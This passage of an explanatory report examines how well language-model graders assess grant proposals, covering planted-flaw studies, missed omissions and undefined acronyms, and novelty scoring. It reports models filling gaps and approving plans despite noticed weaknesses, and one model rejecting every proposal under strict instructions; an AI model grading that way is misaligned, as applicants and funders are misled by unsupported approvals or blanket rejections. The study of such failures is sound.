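Thorne and colleagues tested how many problems of this kind a grader reports when nobody tells it where to look. They altered six EPSRC applications that one university's computer science department had submitted between May 2023 and August 2025. The applications were unpublished, so they are very unlikely to have been in the model's training data. Before choosing the flaws, they asked four experienced EPSRC reviewers to score a section of a proposal and highlight its good and bad passages. The reviewers' complaints shaped the 42 alterations, which fall into six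 "axes": funding, timeline, competency (the team's skills), alignment (fit with the funding call), clarity and impact.

The study compared three grader designs, all using GPT-OSS-20B. In the single-pass design, the model read UKRI's guidance, the funding call and the whole proposal, often more than 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and then wrote a score and comments. In the section-by-section design, it separately reviewed the vision and approach, the team, the costs, and the ethics, usually with some background such as the summary. In the council design, the model took on five personas: a cost analyst, an ethics assessor, a technology evangelist, a methodological sceptic and an impact champion. Each persona wrote a review, and the personas then ranked one another's anonymised reviews. Finally, the model acted as chair and merged the reviews, giving less weight to unusual comments.

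Thorne and colleagues used three other small models to judge whether a review had caught the flaw. Each judge received the review, a description of the flaw and the exact changes to the text. A review earned 1 point if it criticised the flaw or an obvious consequence of it, and half a point if the match was partial or ambiguous. It earned nothing if it missed the flaw or mentioned the altered passage with approval, and complaints that could apply to any proposal didn't count. The majority verdict decided the score. A person also judged 50 of the cases. Two of the models agreed with that person every time, and the third agreed less often.

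Across 7,347 reviews of altered proposals, the graders caught 21.2% of the flaws. The table gives average detection scores, where 1 would mean every review caught the flaw. The figures for each axis and design come from the study's counts of full, partial and missed detections.

| Axis | Example of a planted flaw | One pass | Section by section | Council | All designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Change the aims of the funding call so that the proposal no longer fits | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
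| Funding | Cut staff time from 40% to 1% but leave the staff cost unchanged | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Timeline | Put the milestones out of step with the order of the work | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Impact | Replace the main stakeholders with irrelevant ones | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Competency | Remove a key member of the team | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | Delete the explanation of an acronym | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
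| All flaws | | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

### What the grader's design changed

Reviewing section by section worked best on every axis. The gain was largest for impact flaws, where the detection score rose from 0.05 to 0.32. Thorne and colleagues had expected shorter inputs to help because models reason less well over very long texts, and the trial by Jiang and colleagues also suggests that shorter inputs help.

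Reviewing section by section also made the scores more repeatable, with an intra-class correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for a single pass and 0.11 for the council. Averaging three section-by-section reviews would reach 0.75, the threshold for good reliability. The council would need 24 runs, more than the single pass.

The council did no better than a single pass, although it used seven to eight times as many tokens, the most of any design. The section-by-section design used less than twice as many as a single pass. The researchers stopped the council's runs at the highest reasoning setting a quarter of the way through because they took too long, so its results seem to rest mostly on lower settings. The way the chair merged the reviews may also have hurt the council's performance. If only the cost analyst notices that a salary doesn't match the hours, an instruction to discount unusual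 comments could lead the chair to drop that objection. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a funder that uses several personas could avoid the problem by keeping every objection that someone can verify from the text.

Part of the section-by-section design's advantage may come from harshness. Its scores were about 1.2 points lower than those of the other designs on the six-point scale, and a grader that objects to more things will catch more of the planted flaws. But its scores were also more repeatable, which harshness alone wouldn't explain, so the design itself probably helps. A funder that adopted it would have to adjust any pass mark.

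Splitting the proposal also makes some consistency checks impossible. The model reviewed the cost sections without the approach section, where a work plan usually appears, so it may never have read the budget and the timetable together. It would be better to review the sections separately and then make a few extra requests, each with two sections that should agree. Thorne and colleagues redrew the applicants' timeline charts as text tables, with shaded cells for the active months, so that the model could read them.

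### How far the detection rates can be trusted

The score for alignment flaws is the highest in the table and the hardest to interpret. Thorne and colleagues created these flaws by altering the funding call rather than the proposal. They suspect that the model's training data included many funding calls, which would make an odd one stand out. The model may therefore have flagged the strange call without comparing it closely with the proposal. Without the alignment flaws, the average detection score falls to about 0.18.

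The study used one small model, and its six proposals came from one department. Because some of the flaws are artificial, such as an acronym swapped for a random one, Thorne and colleagues advise reading the detection rates as upper bounds. But the rates could be too low in places, since a reviewer may see a trivial flaw and decide it isn't worth a comment.

No human reviewed the altered proposals, so nobody knows how many of the flaws a panel would have caught. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that physicians in one study caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If grant reviewers are no better than that, 21% is closer to human performance than it looks.

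### Clarity flaws

About a quarter of the reviews in the study involved clarity flaws, and the graders missed nearly all of them. The one-pass grader scored 0.01 on clarity and the council 0.03. Some of the alterations removed information. For example, "1,250 participants across 15 different countries" became "many participants across several countries", and a description of a method lost its explanation of how the method worked. Others removed background facts, linking phrases such as "in light of these findings", or the words that marked a contribution as new. The rest involved acronyms.

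The section-by-section design reached 0.15, but no review in any design flagged a missing acronym expansion or a missing linking phrase. The model did not even question random abbreviations. The section-by-section design's few successes must therefore have come from the other alterations, some of which are as much about completeness as clarity. For example, a proposal that says "many participants" is vague, but it also lacks a sample size.

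The four EPSRC reviewers had no such trouble, even though they read the original proposals, with no explanations removed. Several of their comments were about unexplained acronyms and missing background. They had to reread dense technical sections, and sometimes had to guess why the work mattered or whether it was feasible. Named references, worked examples and clear section headings helped them. All four were computer scientists but not specialists in the proposals' topics, which is common for panellists.

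Clear writing is supposed to spare people this kind of reading. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, the current guideline for trial protocols, opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's rule that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". If the soil chemist uses "WFPS" throughout without saying that it means water-filled pore space, a model will probably know the abbreviation because it is common in soil science, but an ecologist on the panel may not. A clarity score of 5 from this grader would therefore be very weak evidence that the ecologist can follow the proposal.

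### Why a grader might read past unclear writing

Thorne and colleagues suggest that training teaches language models to fill gaps and resolve ambiguity, so the models rarely question unclear terms. This is a hypothesis, because their experiment measured what the reviews contained and could not show why the model left something out.

Some evidence from other tasks supports it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia-style questions, 575 of them ambiguous (for example, "Who was the president?" with no year). Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when simply given a question, the models nearly always answered it, and even the most cautious asked for clarification only about 5% of the time. They asked even less often when given background passages. The study used old models, such as GPT-4.1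 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and answering a question is a different task from reviewing a document. But a model grading a proposal similarly has plenty of context and no instruction to report confusion.

One review by Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of gap-filling. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had it judge a plan for a speech-processing model that was supposed to be efficient, but the plan listed no measurements of computing resources. Claude pointed out the omission, added that the measurements "may be implicitly covered", and rated the plan as sound.

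The habit seems to depend heavily on the instructions. In the pilot experiment in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), models answered questions that their reference material covered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover. Adding a one-sentence instruction to stay within the material cut this to 0%. For an even smaller Llama model, the rate fell from 90% to 6%. The prompt in the grant study included instructions to give a score and a detailed justification, but none to look for undefined terms. A different prompt might have produced a very different result for clarity.

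A rival explanation is that language models are poor at noticing that something is absent, whether or not they could guess what it was. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell which parts of a document had been removed. They did badly, but much better when a placeholder marked each gap. The paper suggests this is because models work by attending to pieces of text, and a deletion leaves no text to attend to. Fox and colleagues found the same pattern in notes of medical consultations. They gave model judges the transcript of a consultation and two versions of the note, one with a single error, and checked which version scored lower. Across eight designs, the judges ranked the two versions correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

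This explanation fits much of the grant study. The funding call with altered aims contained text the model could object to, while deleting a team member or a paragraph of background left nothing to object to. The explanation fits the acronyms less well, because deleting the words "water-filled pore space" still leaves "WFPS" on the page. Gap-filling better explains why the model missed the undefined acronyms.

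The grader may also have detected the problems but left them out as minor. A review has limited space, and unexplained acronyms rarely decide whether a project deserves money. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) hints that limited space matters for finished papers too. A reviewing system called coarse, which gives only its five to ten most important comments, caught 19.6% of the errors planted in a paper's claims, the fewest of any system compared. A funder can partly separate these explanations by asking the grader directly for undefined terms. If it lists them correctly, it could detect them all along, and the funder only needs to change the question.

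### Stronger models on similar tests

No study from 2026 has repeated the grant experiment in full with a leading model, but several have planted errors in other documents. They suggest that stronger models catch far more than 21%.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper, and the weakest system caught 30. Rerunning the same model three times didn't uncover more errors, but combining all the systems raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged the omission, although a careful reviewer would want to know whether the researchers had reported only the results that suited them.

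These figures don't account for false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Some of the remaining comments probably describe real problems in the original papers, but Litvak did not check how many. Without extended reasoning, the same model made 704 comments and caught five fewer errors.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and had each system review clean copies as well. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. The share of errors caught depended most on the choice of model. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. A detailed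 978-line prompt raised Claude to 53% and Gemini to 37% but barely changed GPT-5.5's result. Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. The result for GPT-OSS-20B therefore doesn't show a limit of language models in general.

The same study's results on consistency are encouraging. Many of its planted errors were inconsistent numbers, such as percentages that added up to more than 100 or a figure in the abstract that differed from the one in the text. GPT-5.5 caught about 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% with the long prompt, and 91% when it could also write and run small programs to check the figures. A proposal's budget and work plan contain many numbers that can be checked this way.

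Omissions seem harder for models to detect. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) used GPT-4o, an older model, to check whether climate-policy studies had justified their assumptions. It caught between 86% and 91% of the flaws when the evidence was present but poor, and 45% when the evidence was missing. In the missed cases it usually answered "don't know", which is better than approving the study. Claude Opus 4.8 caught every flaw in the evidence that was present, but it also raised concerns about the clean version in 18 of 22 pairs. A funder that compared the two models only by detection rate would have chosen Opus despite these false alarms.

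The closest test of precise writing on a more recent model comes from engineering. *MARQ* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 look for defects in written requirements, which specify what a system must do. In a typical run, the model found 63% of the defects and wrongly flagged 26% of the sound items. When it worked inside a structured assessor with expert knowledge of what makes a good requirement, it found 83% and wrongly flagged 11%. Here too, explicit questions helped more than a general request to judge quality.

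A high detection rate for planted errors doesn't guarantee good judgment of adequacy. Ho and colleagues reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions by removing the results and keeping the plans. They took 100 of the sound proposals and replaced the experiments with ones that plainly didn't test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Models missed natural weaknesses much more often. On average, 12 models approved 74% of the proposals that the conference's reviewers had scored as unsound. The reviewers had seen the full papers, so Ho and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models approved 65% of the ones that these researchers rejected.

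Stricter instructions did not solve this. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but they also rejected most of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099. In some of the mistaken approvals, the model correctly identified the weakness but decided that familiar datasets and comparisons outweighed it, so the list of objections may be more useful than the verdict on adequacy.

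### Tests to run on a grader or a draft

The most direct test is to delete one element from a proposal and regrade it. A funder could take an old proposal like the soil chemist's, remove the untreated plots, grade both versions ten times with the same instructions, and compare how often the grades for each version cite a lack of untreated plots.

| Deleted element | Objection | Original version | Altered version | Difference |
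|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated plots | Nothing to compare the treated plots with | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90 points |
| Reason for using twelve plots | Sample size not justified | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 points |
| Meaning of "WFPS" | Term not defined | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 points |

The grader reliably notices when the untreated plots are removed. It noticed the missing reason for the sample size nearly as often, in 7 out of 10 cases, but it raised the same objection only slightly less often when the reason was there, so the objection is weak evidence that the reason is missing. The acronym result shows that the funder needs a separate check for undefined terms.

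It is hard to remove every trace of a fact from a document. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their medical notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of their attempts to remove a fact completely failed, mostly because some trace survived or the note no longer read naturally. Proposals also repeat facts, since the summary restates the plan and the budget mentions the staff again. Before concluding that a grader missed a deletion, the tester should search the whole document for the deleted fact. Altering the same fact instead of deleting it, such as by changing twelve plots to two, is also a useful test. A grader that catches the alteration but not the deletion probably has trouble detecting missing information rather than assessing soil science.

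The best remedy so far for omissions in live use is to replace the open question with a list of items to check. Fox and colleagues found that rewording the prompt and voting over repeated runs barely improved their judges, but listing the facts that a medical note should contain and then checking for each one helped. A single prompt that followed this procedure, with more room to reason, caught 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. The best ordinary judge caught 8% at about the same rate of false alarms. A medical note comes with a transcript that shows what it should contain, but a proposal has no equivalent, so its list has to come from the funder's requirements and the research question.

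Applicants can test the clarity of a draft by asking a model to restate the method and checking the restatement. The soil chemist might read that her student will "collect gas in sealed chambers for one hour after each monthly visit". If she never mentioned chambers or the hour, the model has filled a gap that a reviewer would have to fill too. She may miss the gap if the model guesses correctly, because she already knows what she meant. She should therefore ask the model to quote the draft for every detail and to write "not stated" where there is nothing to quote. Comparing several restatements, preferably from different models, can reveal more. If the student samples every plot on the same day in one restatement but over a week in another, the sentence about sampling needs rewriting.

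A list also helps when checking for undefined terms. Ordinary software can extract every abbreviation in a proposal, and a model can then find where the text defines each one or report that it doesn't. The request should name the intended reader, such as an environmental scientist who doesn't work on soil, because a specialist needs fewer definitions. Some false alarms are likely. In Su and Cardie's experiment, most models that were good at recognising ambiguous questions also called many clear questions ambiguous. This check should still flag too much rather than too little, because an applicant can quickly dismiss an unnecessary suggestion to define "DNA".

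## Grading novelty from the proposal text alone

A grader that doesn't search the literature has to judge novelty from its training and from clues in the text. Small offline models usually work this way, since a search about a confidential proposal could reveal its idea to an outside service.

### What the model has to go on

The most useful of these resources is memory. If the model recalls an earlier study of basalt on pasture and names the paper, someone can look it up, and the soil chemist's claim to be first may prove false. But models learn more about crowded fields than about small ones, and nothing about work that appears after their training ends. A model also can't reliably distinguish a study it never saw from one that doesn't exist, so its failure to recall an earlier study is weak evidence of novelty.

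A model can also react to how surprising the text is. Perplexity measures this surprise, and is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the words in the text. Bao and colleagues used four small language models to compute the perplexity of AI-generated hypotheses, given the background to each. The four models' scores were strongly correlated with each other (0.84 to 0.94), but the average perplexity had little or no correlation with how novel scientists found the same hypotheses.

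Phrases such as "no previous study" and "for the first time" provide some evidence of novelty, because most applicants don't lie about such things, but anyone can write these phrases.

Finally, a grader can compare the question with the proposal's own account of earlier work. The two largest studies in this section define novelty roughly this way. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* instructs its model judges to ignore outside knowledge and use only the background papers supplied. Bao and colleagues asked scientists how far each idea went beyond a short summary of the background. In a real proposal, the applicant writes that background. If the soil chemist leaves out a rival's paper, her question will look newer to such a grader.

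### Four things that people call novelty

Suppose other groups have tested basalt on wheat and maize fields, found lower emissions and recommended trying it on grassland, which nobody has done yet. The soil chemist calls her project "lithogenic suppression of nitrous oxide in grazed systems".

| Kind of novelty | Question | The basalt proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording | Do the terms, or their combination, look new? | Yes, since few papers would use "lithogenic suppression" |
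| Unfilled gap | Is the question still unanswered? | Yes, since nobody has measured grazed land |
| Non-obvious question | Would most specialists have failed to think of it? | No, since earlier papers recommended it |
| Substantive advance | Would the answer change what scientists think or do? | Doubtful, since it would probably confirm on one farm what most of them expect |

A grader that reacts to wording and gaps would score this proposal high, and one that looks for surprise would score it low. The funder may still want to pay for it, because filling an obvious gap can be useful. But gaps are easy to find, since an arbitrary restriction can create one, such as measuring emissions from basalt-treated pasture on only one day of the week.

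The chemist could instead ask, in ordinary words, whether earthworms cause the drop in emissions and the rock merely attracts them. Few specialists would expect the question, and if the answer were yes, they would explain the earlier results differently. The idea is also probably false. Bao and colleagues included a similar case in the test that scientists had to pass before rating anything. The background said that pupils in urban schools do worse in science and that researchers had already studied class size. The more novel hypothesis was that busy surroundings train urban pupils' brains to respond fast and reason less, and the less novel one was that their classes are larger. Raters could pass without believing the more novel hypothesis.

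### Machine-generated questions against the originals

RQ-Bench, the benchmark in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tests whether models and experts find the same research questions novel. It contains 1,434 questions from 746 well-cited computer-science papers. For each paper, language models identified the earlier work that most influenced it and the gaps the paper addressed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed the question the paper answered. Human judges checked 50 of these reconstructed questions and agreed that the papers addressed all of them. Six models then read the earlier work and wrote five new questions each. Because a model also worded the reconstructed questions, the benchmark mostly compares the directions that people and models chose, with less influence from differences in wording.

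Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, addressing a gap and non-obviousness. They did this once with each question alone and once with the original question and a model's five questions side by side. The benchmark compares the original with whichever of the five scored highest on each measure. When scored alone, GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.98 from both judges for addressing a gap, while the originals averaged 2.01 from Gemini and 1.96 from DeepSeek.

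Showing the questions side by side broke many ties. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's question higher than the original on non-obviousness in 27% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they saw the two together.

Those win rates alone don't show that the judges prefer machine-generated questions. If a judge ranked the original question and the machine's five at random, with no ties, the highest-ranked of the five would beat the original five times out of six (83%). In the side-by-side scoring, GPT-5.5 won less often than that, 79% of the time with Gemini as judge and 53% with DeepSeek.

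The comparison with experts is more informative. Two experts, who didn't know where the questions came from, compared the non-obviousness of 50 original questions with that of the best of GPT-5.5's five.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the original | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

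The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, and the models agreed with each other on 52%. Agreement between an expert and a model ranged from 22% to 40%. In one case, the background was a paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The original question was how to use tree search, the method such programs use to look ahead, when training language models to reason. GPT-5.5's question was what AlphaZero would need to play well under a particular shogi rule. Both experts found the original question less obvious, while both models chose the shogi question.

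The agreement figures partly reflect each judge's overall preference for one source. Expert 1 chose the original in 78% of pairs and Expert 2 in 56%, so they would agree about 49% of the time even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. The same calculation gives 19% for Expert 1 and Gemini, close to the 22% observed. The models and experts therefore disagreed mainly because they preferred different sources overall, not because they reversed each other's verdicts case by case. With only 50 pairs, even the experts' 11-point margin over chance could be partly luck.

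The originals also had an advantage because they came from successful papers, and an expert who recognised one might have credited it with the paper's later findings. Even so, experts usually chose other questions over the ones that model judges ranked highest, which is a serious problem for a funder that wants to use such scores to find surprising proposals.

### Narrow questions that look new

The experts complained that many machine-generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Simple text comparison didn't detect this. The original questions were closer in meaning to the background papers than the machine-generated ones were, as measured by two embedding models (which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them).

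The model judges did detect narrowness when they were asked to score each question from 0 to 3 for how much it depended on one background paper's method, data or results. Gemini rated even the broadest of GPT-5.5's five questions as narrower than the original in 61% of cases, and as broader in only 7%. Using the broadest of the five favours GPT-5.5, so this result is more convincing than the win rates for novelty.

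Some of this narrowness probably came from the instructions for writing the questions, which required the models to be specific, address a gap they had listed and avoid themes from outside the text. When the researchers removed these constraints, Gemini's best narrowness score fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the originals. But its originality score also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90, and its non-obviousness score fell from 1.81 to 1.46. The judge had apparently been scoring specific detail as novelty. Experts found the new questions broader but still preferred the originals in 62% and 56% of pairs.

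*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* argues that narrowness explains much of what the experts meant by obviousness, but the evidence is thin. In the first set of 50 pairs, choosing the less narrow question matched Expert 1's verdict 72% to 76% of the time, but Expert 2's only 46% to 50%. Always choosing the original question would have matched Expert 1 78% of the time and Expert 2 56%. A funder could ask a grader about narrowness, since the experts themselves raised the problem, but the answer can't replace a judgment of novelty.

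### Scientists rating ideas based on their own papers

Bao and colleagues tested model judges on a much larger scale, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used a model to extract the central puzzle and background from each scientist's recent preprint, leaving out the scientist's own hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses, and each scientist received five clearly different ones. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 sets of ratings. In each set, the scientist scored one idea from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it.

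Three models rated the same ideas with the same rubric: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. The model with web search did best, but no model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any dimension. All three models' scores clustered above the middle of the scale, and explicitly encouraging extreme scores widened the spread by only 0.33 points.

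Giving a judge the scientist's own hypotheses, to convey the scientist's perspective, helped in most settings. But it made novelty ratings less accurate for a judge that could search the literature when that perspective conflicted with the retrieved papers on what was new.

Bao and colleagues also tested the judges on 5,000 pairs of ideas in which the scientist had rated one idea more novel than the other. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge agreed with the scientist.

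| Judge | Scored each idea separately | Chose between the two directly |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |

Gemini often gave both ideas the same score, and the test counted ties as wrong answers, so its 30% accuracy doesn't mean that it usually rated the less novel idea higher. For example, if it tied on 45% of pairs and was right on 55% of the rest, its accuracy would be about 30%. Asking it to choose between the two ideas removed the ties, but the choices changed when Bao and colleagues swapped the order of the ideas or asked which was worse instead of which was better.

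Standard automatic measures of novelty did at most slightly better than chance. These measures included the share of two- and three-word phrases that didn't appear in the background, the distance in meaning from the background, and perplexity. Three leading reward models, which other developers had trained to predict human preferences in general, picked the right idea 47% to 51% of the time.

### A judge trained on the ratings

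Bao and colleagues then trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. It picked the idea the scientist found more novel in 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social science pairs. Versions for medicine and chemistry, which had less training data, reached 67% and 60%. Bao and colleagues compare these results with the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but those reviewers scored the overall quality of finished papers, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

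The trained judge's prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses, so the judge could learn that an idea seems less novel to a scientist who has already proposed something close to it. A funder may not be able to provide this information. A funder grading the basalt proposal, for example, doesn't have a list of each reviewer's unpublished ideas. Still, the result shows that scientists' novelty ratings contain patterns that a model can learn and that general-purpose judges missed.

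Authors rated ideas closer to their own hypotheses as more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to pursue them, but rated them as less novel. An increase of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, went with a novelty rating about 0.3 points lower. This makes sense, since an idea the author has already had isn't new to the author. Authors' preference for ideas like their own therefore can't easily explain why the judges failed on novelty. The ratings are still personal judgments, though, and another specialist might have rated the same idea differently.

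Random variation in the ratings also limits how closely the judges' scores can correlate with them, because most ideas had only one rater. If two equally qualified scientists' ratings would have correlated at 0.4, even a judge that exactly matched the field's average opinion would correlate with a single scientist's ratings at only about √0.4, or 0.63. A correlation of 0.35 is still well below that, but it is better than it looks when compared with 1.

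### A scorer that roughly matched human agreement

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*. They had models look for similarly structured problems in distant fields and borrow the solutions. For example, one model took a method for valuing chess pieces by their position on the board and applied it to short strands of DNA or RNA. To find out whether such ideas were new, Shen and colleagues built a novelty scorer. It retrieves papers from an academic search engine and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ten most relevant, so it doesn't work from the text alone.

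Shen and colleagues tested the scorer on 98 ideas for language-processing research, half from people and half from AI, which experts had already rated from 1 to 10. Its rank correlation was 0.36 with the experts' median ratings and 0.41 with their mean ratings. A yes-or-no version agreed with the experts on whether an idea was novel in 60% to 63% of cases, depending on whether they used the median or the mean, while pairs of experts agreed with each other in 57%. They acknowledge that using combined expert ratings may slightly favour the model.

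They also report that the scorer differed from individual experts by 1.70 points on average, about as much as the experts differed from each other (1.73 points). This is weak evidence of skill. If two experts give an idea 4 and 6, they differ by two points, but a scorer that gives every idea a 5 differs from each of them by only one.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The results are closer than their descriptions suggest. If scores follow a bell curve, a judge whose correlation with the experts is r will choose the right idea from a random pair with probability

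1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which gives 61% for a correlation of 0.35 and 63% for 0.39, the Pearson correlation between Shen and colleagues' scorer and the mean expert rating. The search-equipped judge in Bao and colleagues' study also reached 61% when it compared ideas directly. Bao and colleagues treat this level of agreement as a failure, while Shen and colleagues treat a similar level as a success because experts don't agree with each other much either.

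The studies also measure different kinds of novelty. Shen and colleagues' scorer checks whether anyone has already applied a given solution to a given problem, and retrieved papers can help answer that. The experts in the RQ-Bench study judged non-obviousness, which depends on what a specialist would have thought of. A judge could do well at the first task and badly at the second.

The mix of AI-generated and human ideas also matters. Experts rated the AI-generated half of the 98 language-processing ideas as more novel on average, whereas the experts in RQ-Bench preferred the questions behind published papers. A judge that favoured AI-generated ideas would have agreed with the experts in the first study and disagreed with them in the second. Analysing the AI-generated and human halves separately would help to show whether this happened.

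Agreement should also be higher when ideas differ widely. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study compared ideas that all addressed the same puzzle and all came from AI. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, compared ideas from their analogy method with ideas from a simpler request to borrow from other fields. With Claude generating the ideas, the scorer gave the analogy-based ideas an average of 5.5 out of 10 and the others 3.1. Four researchers compared pairs of ideas from the two methods and judged the analogy-based idea more novel 78% of the time. They considered 67% of the analogy-based ideas reasonable approaches, compared with 86% of the others, so choosing the most novel ideas would have meant accepting more unreasonable ones.

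The research field and the model used as judge could explain some of the remaining difference, but no study varied them separately. Bao and colleagues left out computer science, which supplied all the ideas in the other two tests of judges. They also used older models as judges than RQ-Bench did, and all the judges predate the strongest models of late 2026. A newer model would probably recall more of the literature, but it is harder to predict whether it would also agree with specialists about what is obvious.

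### Asking about each kind of novelty separately

A funder that can't search the literature should at least avoid asking for a single novelty score. The grader can instead list the closest earlier studies it recalls and describe what the proposal would add to each. Someone then has to check that those studies exist, since models sometimes invent references. If the list is empty, the grader should report "none recalled" rather than give a high score.

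To test for obviousness, the funder could give a model only the background and ask it many times what researchers should study next. If trying basalt on pasture comes up in 14 of 20 runs, the soil chemist's question is probably obvious. If it never comes up, that is much weaker evidence that the question is novel, because models often fail to generate the questions researchers actually pursue. In RQ-Bench, even the closest of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged only 1.33 on a scale of 0 to 4 for overlap with the original, where 1 means the same topic but a different question. This suggested procedure still needs testing against expert judgments.

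## Checking novelty against the literature

A grader that can search the literature may find an earlier paper with the same idea, and anyone can then read that paper to check the applicant's claim to be first. Most search-based checkers follow roughly the same steps and can miss the relevant paper at any of them.

### From claim to quoted evidence

The grader starts by listing what the proposal claims is new. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a checker called ClaimNov that extracts one to four claims from a proposal and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result. The wording of a claim can determine the outcome. Hundreds of papers would match a claim as broad as "Basalt changes soil chemistry", but none would match "Basalt lowers emissions from one farm's pasture, sampled monthly for 24 months". Someone should therefore read the list before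 the search begins.

The next step is to write several searches for each claim, because other researchers may have used different words or worked in another field.

| Search | Papers it might add |
|---|---|
| basalt, nitrous oxide, pasture | Studies that use the soil chemist's own words |
| enhanced rock weathering, N2O, grassland | Studies of crushed rock as a way to absorb carbon dioxide |
| silicate amendment, denitrification, grazed soil | Studies of the soil microbes that produce the gas |
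| volcanic ash, pasture, gas emissions | Studies of natural eruptions |

*pAI/MSc* (2026) describes an AI system for research on machine-learning theory. Its literature agent is told to assume that the central claim is already known and to look for the proof. This is a better instruction than "find related work", which the agent can satisfy with papers that don't cast doubt on the claim's novelty.

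Keyword searches alone may miss many relevant papers. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) built a novelty checker for conference papers that runs five keyword searches and also collects every paper each submission cites. On 100 submissions, the ten top-ranked papers from the keyword searches alone overlapped only 32% with the full system's. The checker therefore depends heavily on the submission's own reference list, and a rival's paper is harder to find if the applicant leaves it out. Following citations to and from the closest papers is another way to find it.

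The searches may return hundreds of papers, so the grader has to rank them. Afzal and colleagues first order them by similarity of meaning, then have a language model reorder them by method, problem and claimed novelty, and keep the top 20. Similarity of meaning mostly detects a shared topic. If the soil chemist proposed that earthworms cause the drop in emissions, an earlier trial of basalt on pasture would rank near the top even if it never mentioned earthworms. *NoveltyScope* (2026) warns that papers on the same task may use different methods, and that papers with different terminology may describe a similar mechanism. Some scoring formulas nevertheless count a shared topic against a proposal. In *LigBench* (2026), similarity to the retrieved papers determines 70% of the novelty score, and a language model's own estimate determines the rest. A surprising idea in a crowded field could therefore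 score lower than a routine idea in a field with few papers.

The grader then compares each claim with the claims in the papers it found. ClaimNov rates how far an earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). These papers are invented:

| Earlier paper | Coverage of "basalt lowers nitrous oxide emissions from grazed pasture" |
|---|---|
| Found lower emissions from pasture soil in pots, without animals | 4 |
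| Found lower emissions from a wheat field | 3 |
| Spread basalt on grazed pasture but measured only plant growth | 2 |

ClaimNov converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. It then averages them from highest to lowest, giving each rating half the weight of the one before:

coverage = (0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.61

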